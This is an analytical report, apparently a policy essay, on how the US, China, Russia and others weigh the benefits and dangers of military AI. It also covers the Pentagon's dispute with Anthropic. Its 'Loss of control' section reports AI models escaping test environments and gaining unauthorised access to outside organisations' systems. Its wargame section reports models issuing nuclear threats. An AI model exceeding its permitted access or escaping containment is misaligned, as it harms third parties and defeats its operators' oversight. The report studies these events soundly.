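These studies don't show that a chatbot is likely to start a nuclear war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, and none of the researchers wants to change that. A model is more likely to affect a war by giving advice, as Claude did when it ranked targets in Iran. Whether bad advice leads to escalation depends on how people respond to it, which these games didn't test because they had no human players.

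Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested human leaders in the same scenarios, so their results can't show that people would have been more careful. In one earlier experiment, in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and American national security experts the same simulated crisis with China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". This claim is fairly modest and concerns models that militaries have since replaced.

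The simulations are more useful as evidence about reliability. A staff officer who asks a model about a crisis once and gets a measured answer may not realise that asking again would have produced a nuclear threat. A military that tests a model in calm conditions can't assume it will behave the same way under a deadline. These problems would matter even if the model's answers were, on average, no more aggressive than a general's.

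### Loss of control

Operators lose control of an AI system when it does something they did not intend and they can't stop it in time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats such behaviour as misalignment, in which a system pursues goals different from the ones people meant to give it. Even a model that has not turned against its owner can do serious damage if it is ordered to break into a target and attacks the wrong computers.

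Something close to this happened several times in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*). OpenAI said it expected such attacks to become more common as models get better at hacking.

Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

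According to TechSpot, the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Most of the runs presumably had no live connection to misuse, so this rate isn't the chance that a model will misbehave when it can.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Because the access was deliberate, a misconfiguration can't explain this case. In October, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported further attempts during testing.

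Anthropic has said it plans to assess how the model behaved in the institute's test. It has also given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to the records for an independent investigation of the incidents in Anthropic's own tests, under an initial eight-week agreement.

Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks. A military hacking unit would probably also want a model without those safeguards, since they would interfere with its work. If an American unit's model strayed into a Chinese military network, Chinese officers would see an American attack and could not easily tell that nobody had ordered it. Loss of control could then lead to escalation, much as in Payne's accident rule.

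The official response in Washington focused on the companies. A bill unveiled two days after OpenAI's disclosure would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By 4 August the White House had settled on a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A week later, 51 House Democrats demanded explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* describes criticism from both parties of the administration's limited response.

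### An enemy's AI

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on military AI and Chinese-American competition in July 2023. In the announcement (CNAS, 2023), lead authors Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan warn that China reveals little about its military AI and could surprise the United States with secret breakthroughs. They expect most changes in the near and medium term to be "incremental and narrow", but think revolutionary ones are possible later.

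A government that can't see what its rival is building has to guess. Most defence ministries would rather waste money by overestimating the rival than risk losing a war by underestimating it. Secrecy can therefore lead a government to build military AI to counter a rival's system that nobody has shown to exist.

The same report examines five ways in which military AI could make relations between the two countries less stable, and recommends steps to reduce the risks. It thus warns of both Chinese AI and the consequences of two militaries adopting AI at once. It is reasonable to hold both concerns, but a single answer to "How dangerous is military AI?" could not express them. A survey of American national security practitioners that includes this question needs to specify whose AI it means.

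Building more military AI also doesn't always protect a country from an enemy's AI. A better attack drone won't shoot down the enemy's drones, and a new model may soon help the enemy if others can copy its abilities through distillation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also warns of adversarial attacks, which exploit weaknesses in an AI system. If an army relies on software to recognise tanks, its enemy has a reason to learn how to fool that software. Against some of these dangers, better defences or simpler backup systems would help more than another advanced model.

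### Who bears the risk

Targeting errors mostly kill people on the other side, as in Minab, and those people usually have no say in how carefully anyone checks the target list. The state that makes the error may also suffer, by losing allies' support or hitting its own forces. The West Point task tested the ability to tell friend from foe, where a mistake could mean shooting down one's own aircraft.

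An enemy's AI mainly threatens the state that fears it, but escalation endangers both rivals, and a nuclear war would also harm countries outside the conflict. Loss of control could hurt the system's owner, though in the July 2026 incidents the harm fell on outside organisations. If people permanently lost control of a much more capable AI, everyone would face the consequences, including countries that had never built any AI.

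Economists call harm that falls on others an externality. Suppose a new weapon is worth 10 to the country that builds it and does expected harm of 30, only 3 of it to that country. The world suffers a net loss of 20, but the builder gains 7. A government that counts only the harm to itself will build the weapon, even if its experts have estimated every figure correctly.

This is a reason to expect governments to discount the threats from their own AI, as the second step of the argument claims, even if they understand those threats. The discount has limits because a rival may retaliate for the harm it suffers, and so harm the builder in turn. Since one country's AI can harm another, rivals also have an interest in the safety of each other's systems. If a Chinese early-warning system mistook a flock of birds for American missiles, the United States could suffer much of the harm, so American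 officials have a selfish reason to want China to test such systems thoroughly.

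## How the United States weighs gains against threats

The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, has been unusually blunt in ranking the dangers of military AI. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders and senior officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

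### Two risks in one sentence

In that sentence, Hegseth compares two risks but leaves out what the military gains from AI, though those gains are part of why delay is harmful. Slow adoption could hurt the United States even if it had no rival, because its forces would go without useful tools for longer. It could also let a rival overtake them.

The rest of the memo suggests that Hegseth has both harms in mind but thinks mostly about the rival. He expects AI to make American forces "more lethal and efficient", which any military would want. But he leads up to that sentence by calling military AI "a race for the foreseeable future", and elsewhere he treats "the AI arms race" as established fact. He never names China in the unclassified text. He also assumes that the United States is ahead, so he fears losing its lead.

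It is less clear what Hegseth means by "alignment". He seems more likely to mean it in the technical sense, because the next paragraph is about frontier models. AI developers call a model aligned if it pursues the goals people meant to give it, so he would be telling his staff to tolerate models that sometimes do things nobody intended. But in the rest of the memo he uses the word in its ordinary office sense. The strategy is "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan, and officials must make sure that existing guidance "aligns with" the memo. The sentence could therefore be about offices that start work before they have all agreed on a plan.

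Hegseth also does not say how imperfect a model's alignment can be. No model is perfectly aligned, and his phrase could cover both a model that writes clumsy summaries and one that picks the wrong buildings as targets. Read literally, his sentence means that delay is a greater risk than either.

### Orders that put speed first

Along with that sentence, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly the main projects deploy and to report the results every month. One of those projects develops AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

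The office must also arrange with AI companies so the department can deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". The requirement sets a target and doesn't show that anyone has met it.

Hegseth also orders officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas that include data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". He could mean obstacles that delay testing or testing itself as an obstacle, but either way he wants it to take less time. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Many of the Pentagon's AI safeguards are its own policies rather than statutes, so on paper the board has wide power to set them aside.

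Officials must also approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war", which can reverse a decision. Suppose fixing a flaw in a new model would take six months, the chance of war in that time is 2 per cent, and fighting the war without the model would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is then 2. If the expected harm from using the flawed model is 5, the department should wait. But an official who treats the war as certain will put the expected harm from waiting at 100 and field the model. The flaw might also do more harm in a war, but it would have to do 20 times as much before waiting looked as good as fielding the model.

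The assumption was plausible in January 2026, since the United States attacked Iran seven weeks later. But a military that always assumes it is at war will accept risks in peacetime that only a war could justify.

The last of these orders comes under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

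### What earlier policies required

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. Hegseth neither repeals nor mentions these principles in his memo, but he orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

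The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. It sends many proposed weapons to senior officials for review. The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires these officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon must go through the same steps again if changes to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings take it outside the earlier approval.

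This would be hard to reconcile with a monthly supply of new models. If an autonomous weapon ran on a frontier model, each replacement might need another two senior approvals. So far the conflict is hypothetical. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

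President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 covered the intelligence agencies as well as the military. Like Hegseth, Biden warned that the United States could lose ground to its competitors if it adopted AI too slowly. But an accompanying framework banned some uses and required agencies to assess and monitor others that could do serious harm. He and Hegseth differed on how much caution the country could exercise while trying to stay ahead.

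### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives more space than Hegseth's memo to what the United States gains from AI. Trump writes that AI can protect American troops and make operations more precise, with less harm to civilians, which would be worth having even without a rival. He also promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", which the United States can only have relative to a rival.

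The June memorandum sets stricter safety requirements than the January memo. Military AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test it rigorously. Trump defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI developers mean by alignment. He also ordered officials to develop standard methods for testing AI in national security and to plan a test range. In the same memorandum, he told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but did not explain how to decide which barriers are unnecessary.

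Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. CSIS also wants the new version to treat the kill chain itself as a weapon system. The current policy focuses on the weapon, but decision-support software like Maven can shape a strike without being a weapon.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for a more modest update of the definitions. In a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

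The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 version may still be in force. The Pentagon may be late, or it may be struggling to reconcile the January memo's emphasis on speed with the June memorandum's requirement for control. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which could contain some of the new rules on autonomous weapons.

### The dispute with Anthropic

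The "any lawful use" rule led to a conflict with Anthropic. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for military users banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans but allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

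In autumn 2025, before Hegseth's memo, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them.

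Amodei shares much of the Pentagon's outlook. He wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. His objection to autonomous weapons was about timing and safeguards, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, the limits would have prevented very little at the time. The dispute was mainly about who decides and what the military might want later.

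On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

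Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, and Central Command used Claude to rank targets.

The government's position then shifted several times. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written on 2 March that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat. Two days later he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

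The courts have also disagreed. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and struck down one of two designations. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it.

A month later, on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way. It voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring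 it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The majority's fear could come true without a hidden off switch, because Anthropic trains each model before handing it over and a refusal learned in training could surface during an operation. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin's record contains no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The Pentagon tests new Claude models before approving them, which gives it a chance to find such refusals, but it will have less time to look if it has to field each model within 30 days.

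This dispute complicates the January memo, in which Hegseth told his department to put speed above the risks of imperfect alignment. To a commander, a model that follows its maker's rules instead of the commander's wishes is imperfectly aligned. Yet when the risk was that a company's values might limit the military, Hegseth was willing to give up a model he admired, though the Pentagon's other suppliers made this easier. The episode suggests that officials take loss of control very seriously when they think they might lose it to a company.

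### The case for the policy

Hegseth's argument for speed is partly about safety. He writes that frontier models are getting "smarter and more robust every day", and that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". If he is right, waiting leaves troops with an older system that makes more mistakes. This is a good argument when someone has checked that the new model does the same job better, but it is weaker otherwise, because a model can improve on average and still get worse at a particular military task.

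Michael states the competitive argument in the Department of War's press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Trump adds in the June memorandum that competitors have developed military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". On this view, American delay would give less careful militaries an advantage without making the world safer.

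Supporters of "any lawful use" argue that the president and Congress should make the rules for the armed forces because voters elect them. Hegseth objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) makes the same argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but says a supplier the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses.

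According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack would not have time to do that. The appeals court's majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from another supplier, but they are less convincing as a justification for punishing Anthropic, which had offered to help the military switch. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented from the appeals ruling, made a similar criticism at a hearing in May, calling Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

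### The critics and Congress

Critics doubt that "lawful" is a strong enough limit. Amodei gives the example that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. The law dates from a time when nobody could read so many records. AI can now combine them into a picture of almost anyone's life, and a contract that permits any lawful use would allow the government to do this.

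The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, so a company that agrees to any lawful use has no guarantee that the directive's safeguards will last. If Hegseth loosened them, the company's model could go into weapons that the 2023 version would have held back, without any change to the company's contract.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, makes the broader complaint that the June memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights while speeding up deployment. This is still hard to judge because the memorandum leaves most of its safeguards to later guidance.

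Some members of Congress want to put the safeguards into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, finished on 10 June. The draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase already in the directive. Commanders and operators would also have to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

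Copying the policy into a statute would stop Hegseth from dropping the requirement by rewriting the directive. It would also stop the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it, because the board's power does not extend to statutes. The phrase would remain vague, since "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgement a particular weapon needs.

Congress has already passed a narrower measure on notifying lawmakers when the Pentagon waives the directive, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification makes it harder to waive the directive quietly but doesn't prevent a waiver. The House "kill switch" bill that followed OpenAI's July disclosure is aimed at AI companies, not the military's use of their models.

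### Whether one memo shows what a government thinks

Hegseth's memo is much better evidence than a speech because it comes from the head of the department and contains orders, deadlines and spending rules. The government would have had little reason to order monthly reports on how fast it was deploying AI if it only wanted to sound tough. Five months after the memo, the president endorsed its general direction.

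But Hegseth was also trying to change his own department. He told officials that they "must accept" a ranking of risks, which suggests that some of them disagreed with it. The memo therefore shows what he wanted the Pentagon to believe. It also refers to a classified annex, which might contain a more candid view of the dangers.

Other parts of the American government have weighed military AI's gains and threats differently. The Senate committee drafted a law to protect human judgement in the same week that Trump ordered the directive rewritten. Judges disagreed over whether the Pentagon's fear of Anthropic was reasonable. Even within the executive branch, Trump asks for steerable AI in his memorandum, while Hegseth tells officials in his to accept imperfect alignment.

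The ranking could also change with the next secretary. The 2020 principles came from Trump's own first administration, so the shift since then isn't simply a difference between parties. The fear of falling behind has been steadier and more widely expressed. Will Roper voiced it in 2020, Biden in 2024 and Hegseth in 2026. But the evidence that American leaders think imperfect alignment matters less than falling behind comes mostly from one secretary, and it depends partly on what he meant by "alignment".

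## How China, Russia and other states weigh gains against threats

China's leaders publish much less than American ones about how they weigh the dangers of military AI. Outside researchers therefore rely on Chinese military journals, the army's newspaper and procurement notices. They have found much enthusiasm for military AI in these sources, along with many of the fears Western officials have. It is less clear how much of either comes from the leadership.

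### Overtaking on a curve

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives it modern weapons, informatization links them through digital networks, and intelligentization adds AI to interpret the data and speed up decisions. The PLA calls war organised around AI "intelligentized warfare". China's National Defense University described it as the dominant form of future conflict in its *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, as Mayer explains in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025). But according to Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), the PLA has not published official guidance on the concept and deliberately keeps its definition vague.

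Bresnick quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, as calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". The phrase comes from racing, where a trailing car may find it easier to pass at a bend than on a straight. The United States spent decades building its lead in submarines and satellites, but if AI changes which strengths decide a war, China might pull ahead without first matching that lead.

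This hope is for relative gain, so it does not fit neatly into either of the two claims in step two of the argument. A country without rivals could not gain in this way, because it would have nobody to overtake. The hope isn't quite a fear of falling behind either, since many Chinese experts think their country is behind already. It gives China a particular reason to be wary of limits, because an agreement that froze military AI at today's level would leave America's older advantages in place. But if the Chinese government expected to lose the competition in AI as well, a freeze would keep it from falling further behind.

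### What Chinese experts write about the dangers

Chinese experts tend to see AI as an opportunity for their country and to believe the United States is ahead in using it. Bresnick, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, read 130 Chinese-language journal articles published from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12.

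Many of these writers distrust the technology. They complain that nobody can explain how it reaches its conclusions, that small changes to an image can fool it, and that it can't tell combatants from civilians. Some worry that people could lose control of it. Most of the writers Bresnick cites also think that AI and related technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes, fuel an arms race and make escalation harder to control. They repeatedly call AI a "double-edged sword". Yet they appear to favour building it, because they see it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

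That is almost exactly what step two describes, where people know the threats but judge the gains to be greater. However, Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they can't show how common such worries are among Chinese experts in general. Many of the obstacles are also reasons to work harder rather than hold back. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so the PLA has little combat data to train its software on. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that some military data is still on paper, which a navy can fix by digitising its records. The danger of accidental escalation is a better reason for restraint, but Bresnick mentions only one expert who explicitly urges caution in applying military AI.

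The PLA's newspaper has published similar fears. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. More than a third, 132, dealt with military uses of AI. The most common use was helping commanders make decisions, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons (27), influencing what people on the other side think and feel (14), and keeping track of the battlefield (10). The newspaper's writers warned of weapons that escape control, unintended first strikes, and fighting that moves faster than politicians can decide.

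According to Takagi, these writers remain so hopeful because they expect AI to produce new forms of war in which many old problems stop mattering. One article draws a comparison with early twentieth-century London, which had 300,000 horses and streets lined with manure until the motor car made the problem disappear. The comparison could explain why AI might remove old difficulties of war, such as commanders having too much information to read. It does not address the dangers in the previous paragraph, because AI itself would cause those.

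The writers' second reason is a version of the first-mover argument, expressed in the slogan that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. Takagi gives one historical example against this argument and one for it. Theorists in the 1920s wrongly expected bombers to win wars alone, but in 1940 Germany beat France, which had more and better tanks, because Germany had worked out a new way to use tanks. The German example is a stronger argument for working out early how to use AI than for buying it early.

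In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research was about using AI to find and strike targets faster, and a smaller part was about logistics. They found little on escalation or on AI that escapes human control, both of which Western specialists discuss often. They suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest in these dangers, discuss them only in secret, or leave them to civilians.

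A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is the choice of sources. The 16 journals they reviewed have titles like *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Computer Engineering and Applications*. An engineer writing there about flight paths for drone swarms has no particular reason to bring up nuclear war, and an American engineer in a similar journal probably wouldn't either. Bresnick's collection, by contrast, included articles on strategic stability and ethics. Chinese military writers may also have lost interest in escalation after 2023. Wang and colleagues searched *PLA Daily* by keyword, while Takagi covered every theory article for a year, so the two studies can't show whether the newspaper changed.

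Most of the dangers that Wang and colleagues found could cause a military to lose a battle. An enemy could feed the software fake signals or exploit a hidden backdoor. Commanders could end up in "information cocoons", seeing only the options that the software offers them. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned about an arms race, but their example was "an individual hegemonic country" that would intervene abroad more readily once it had autonomous weapons. They feared American AI, and building Chinese AI is an obvious response to that fear.

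### What the PLA tries to buy

The PLA's purchasing is a useful check on this writing. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analyses more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, or invitations to bid, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests have since gone offline, and the study does not cite individual ones, so other researchers can't easily check its interpretation of them.

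One PLA request is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others are for software that recognises submarines from sonar data, tracks satellites for possible targeting, or predicts social unrest from news and social media. The PLA also wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" to swap faces in videos and generate false scenes, with a searchable library of material in at least ten languages. Many requests concern the sea and space, where the United States is strong. This focus fits the hope of overtaking on a curve much better than a general wish for efficiency.

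Most of the budgets were small, and deadlines were often only three to six months away. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting. They found no requests for major weapons, but the published notices leave out classified projects and don't show whether the PLA adopted any of the products. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* covers the next stage, using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, 1,222 of which won only one. So the PLA did pay for many of these projects, but a contract doesn't mean that it got a working system. Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting in combat.

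The PLA is interested in decision support partly because it doubts its own officers. Its leaders complain of "five incapables", which include trouble judging a situation, making independent decisions and handling surprises. A program that recommends a bad plan in 15 cases out of 100 would help an army whose officers choose badly in 25, but harm one whose officers choose badly in 10. The PLA could therefore be right to adopt software that a more confident army would reject. But officers who struggle to judge a situation will also struggle to notice when the software has misjudged it, so the same weakness also makes the software more dangerous. PLA writers seem aware of this, and several call for more training in how to use AI.

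### Buying in spite of the fears

The PLA's orders for cheap prototypes with short deadlines don't show that it listened to its experts' warnings and overruled them, because a cautious buyer might place the same orders to find out whether a technology could be trusted. The PLA also asked for tools that detect deepfakes and find backdoors in its networks, which address some of the experts' fears.

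The fears and the purchases also partly concern different uses of AI. Experts worry most about weapons that escape control and about AI near nuclear forces, while most of the requests in the study are for software that collects or analyses data. An office can order a program that recognises ships without deciding anything about autonomous weapons. But decision support has its own dangers. Probasco and colleagues warn that China could misread American signals in a crisis if it relied on AI to interpret world events.

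Years of published worry about military AI did not stop the PLA from buying a very broad range of it, so an American official should not read a worried article by a Chinese colonel as a sign that China will hold back. The PLA's speed may also make other countries less likely to show restraint. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States respond by reforming its own purchasing.

### Whether the writing reflects the leadership's view

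Researchers turned to journal articles by Chinese officers and engineers because official plans are no better a guide. CSET calls high-level plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice" and notes that critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". Bresnick argues that the officers and engineers have little reason to mislead foreigners, since they write in Chinese for other Chinese specialists.

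They may have other reasons to slant what they write. Criticising the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treats recommendations as indirect criticism, reasoning that an author who urges China to build better sensors probably thinks the current ones are poor. This is sensible, but describing a technology as promising and unfinished can also help engineers get funding. One of the harshest articles about Chinese sensors came from the vice-chairman of a sensor industry association, who wanted the government to fund sensor companies.

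*PLA Daily* is closer to China's leadership because it is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Its editors give a third of their theory articles to AI, which strongly suggests that the leadership considers the subject important. But the articles contradict one another. Some predict that AI will plan better than most commanders, while others insist that people will always decide the outcome of wars. The leadership evidently allows officers to write that military AI might run out of control, but it may not share that fear.

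The remarks by Xi Jinping that researchers quote mostly urge faster development. In March 2025 he told military delegates to "accelerate the development of new quality combat power", which a PLA general said includes AI. These remarks support step one of the argument, but they don't show how Xi ranks the dangers.

Chinese leaders may worry most about military AI's threat to political control. Yet Wang and colleagues found no articles in PLA publications specifically about making military AI "politically reliable", although other parts of the government penalise AI output that defames the PLA. They suggest the PLA may take political reliability for granted. The Pentagon, by contrast, has fought in court over whether a company's values could affect a model it supplies.

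*Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a statement to the United Nations by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, urges major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage through AI". It calls for preventing an arms race and keeping weapons under human control. It also accepts that countries will go on "enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities", so it would not require China's military to cancel any purchases.

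By contrast, Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in the same year that intelligentization should create "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". That sounds much like the advantage that China's diplomats want others to give up. Fu was encouraging a Chinese audience and the diplomats were addressing foreigners, so neither text is a reliable guide to what the leadership thinks. The diplomats' request would also require China to give up little while the United States is ahead. China later declined to sign the document of the 2026 REAIM summit on responsible military AI.

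### Russia's case against new rules

The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) collects statements from the European Union and 31 states, including China but not the United States. The General Assembly had asked for views on both opportunities and challenges, so listing both is not evidence that a government has weighed them. What each government leaves out and what it wants done are more revealing.

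Russia is the most openly favourable of the military powers considered here. It argues that AI weapons can be more effective than human operators and can hit military targets more accurately, with less danger to civilians. It also argues that they can reduce harm from operators' mistakes, mental state or "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Removing the influence of those beliefs could mean that a machine won't kill civilians out of religious hatred, but also that it won't refuse an order on grounds of conscience, which many people would count as a danger.

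Russian officials treat the risks of military AI as engineering problems, to be solved by testing, training, protection against intruders and a way to stop a mission. They do not mention escalation or an arms race. They see "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions and reject the phrase "meaningful human control" as having no legal basis. Russia accepts that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, but it wants each state to choose its own form of control. When a weapon does not work as intended, Russia would allow intervention by a human operator or by "an upper-level control system", which might be another machine.

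Russia's conduct in Ukraine is consistent with this position. Its forces use some autonomous drones, though Wang and colleagues note that people still fly most drones in the war by hand. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient, but Ukraine accuses it of systematically breaking the laws of war, which makes that argument less persuasive.

However, Russia's use of these drones is weak evidence of what it believes about AI, because Ukraine uses similar ones and takes almost the opposite position at the United Nations. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to let a drone finish its attack on its own, whatever their governments think of the long-term risks.

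### Ukraine, South Korea and Britain

Ukraine gave the United Nations a list of six risks of military AI but no list of benefits. It warns that competition over AI weapons could set off a more dangerous round of the global arms race, and that people could lose control of critical military processes. It also fears that "hasty integration of underdeveloped AI" into weapons will kill more civilians. Ukraine itself has had to integrate AI into weapons more hastily than most countries, and says it does so only in self-defence.

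This is about as close as a real government comes to the second claim in step two, that going without the technology would be worse than its threats. Ukraine may well wish that nobody had these weapons, but being the only side without them would be too dangerous. The statement is also aimed at the Western partners Ukraine depends on, who like to hear about responsible AI. In it, Ukraine points out that it has endorsed a series of Western-backed declarations on the subject.

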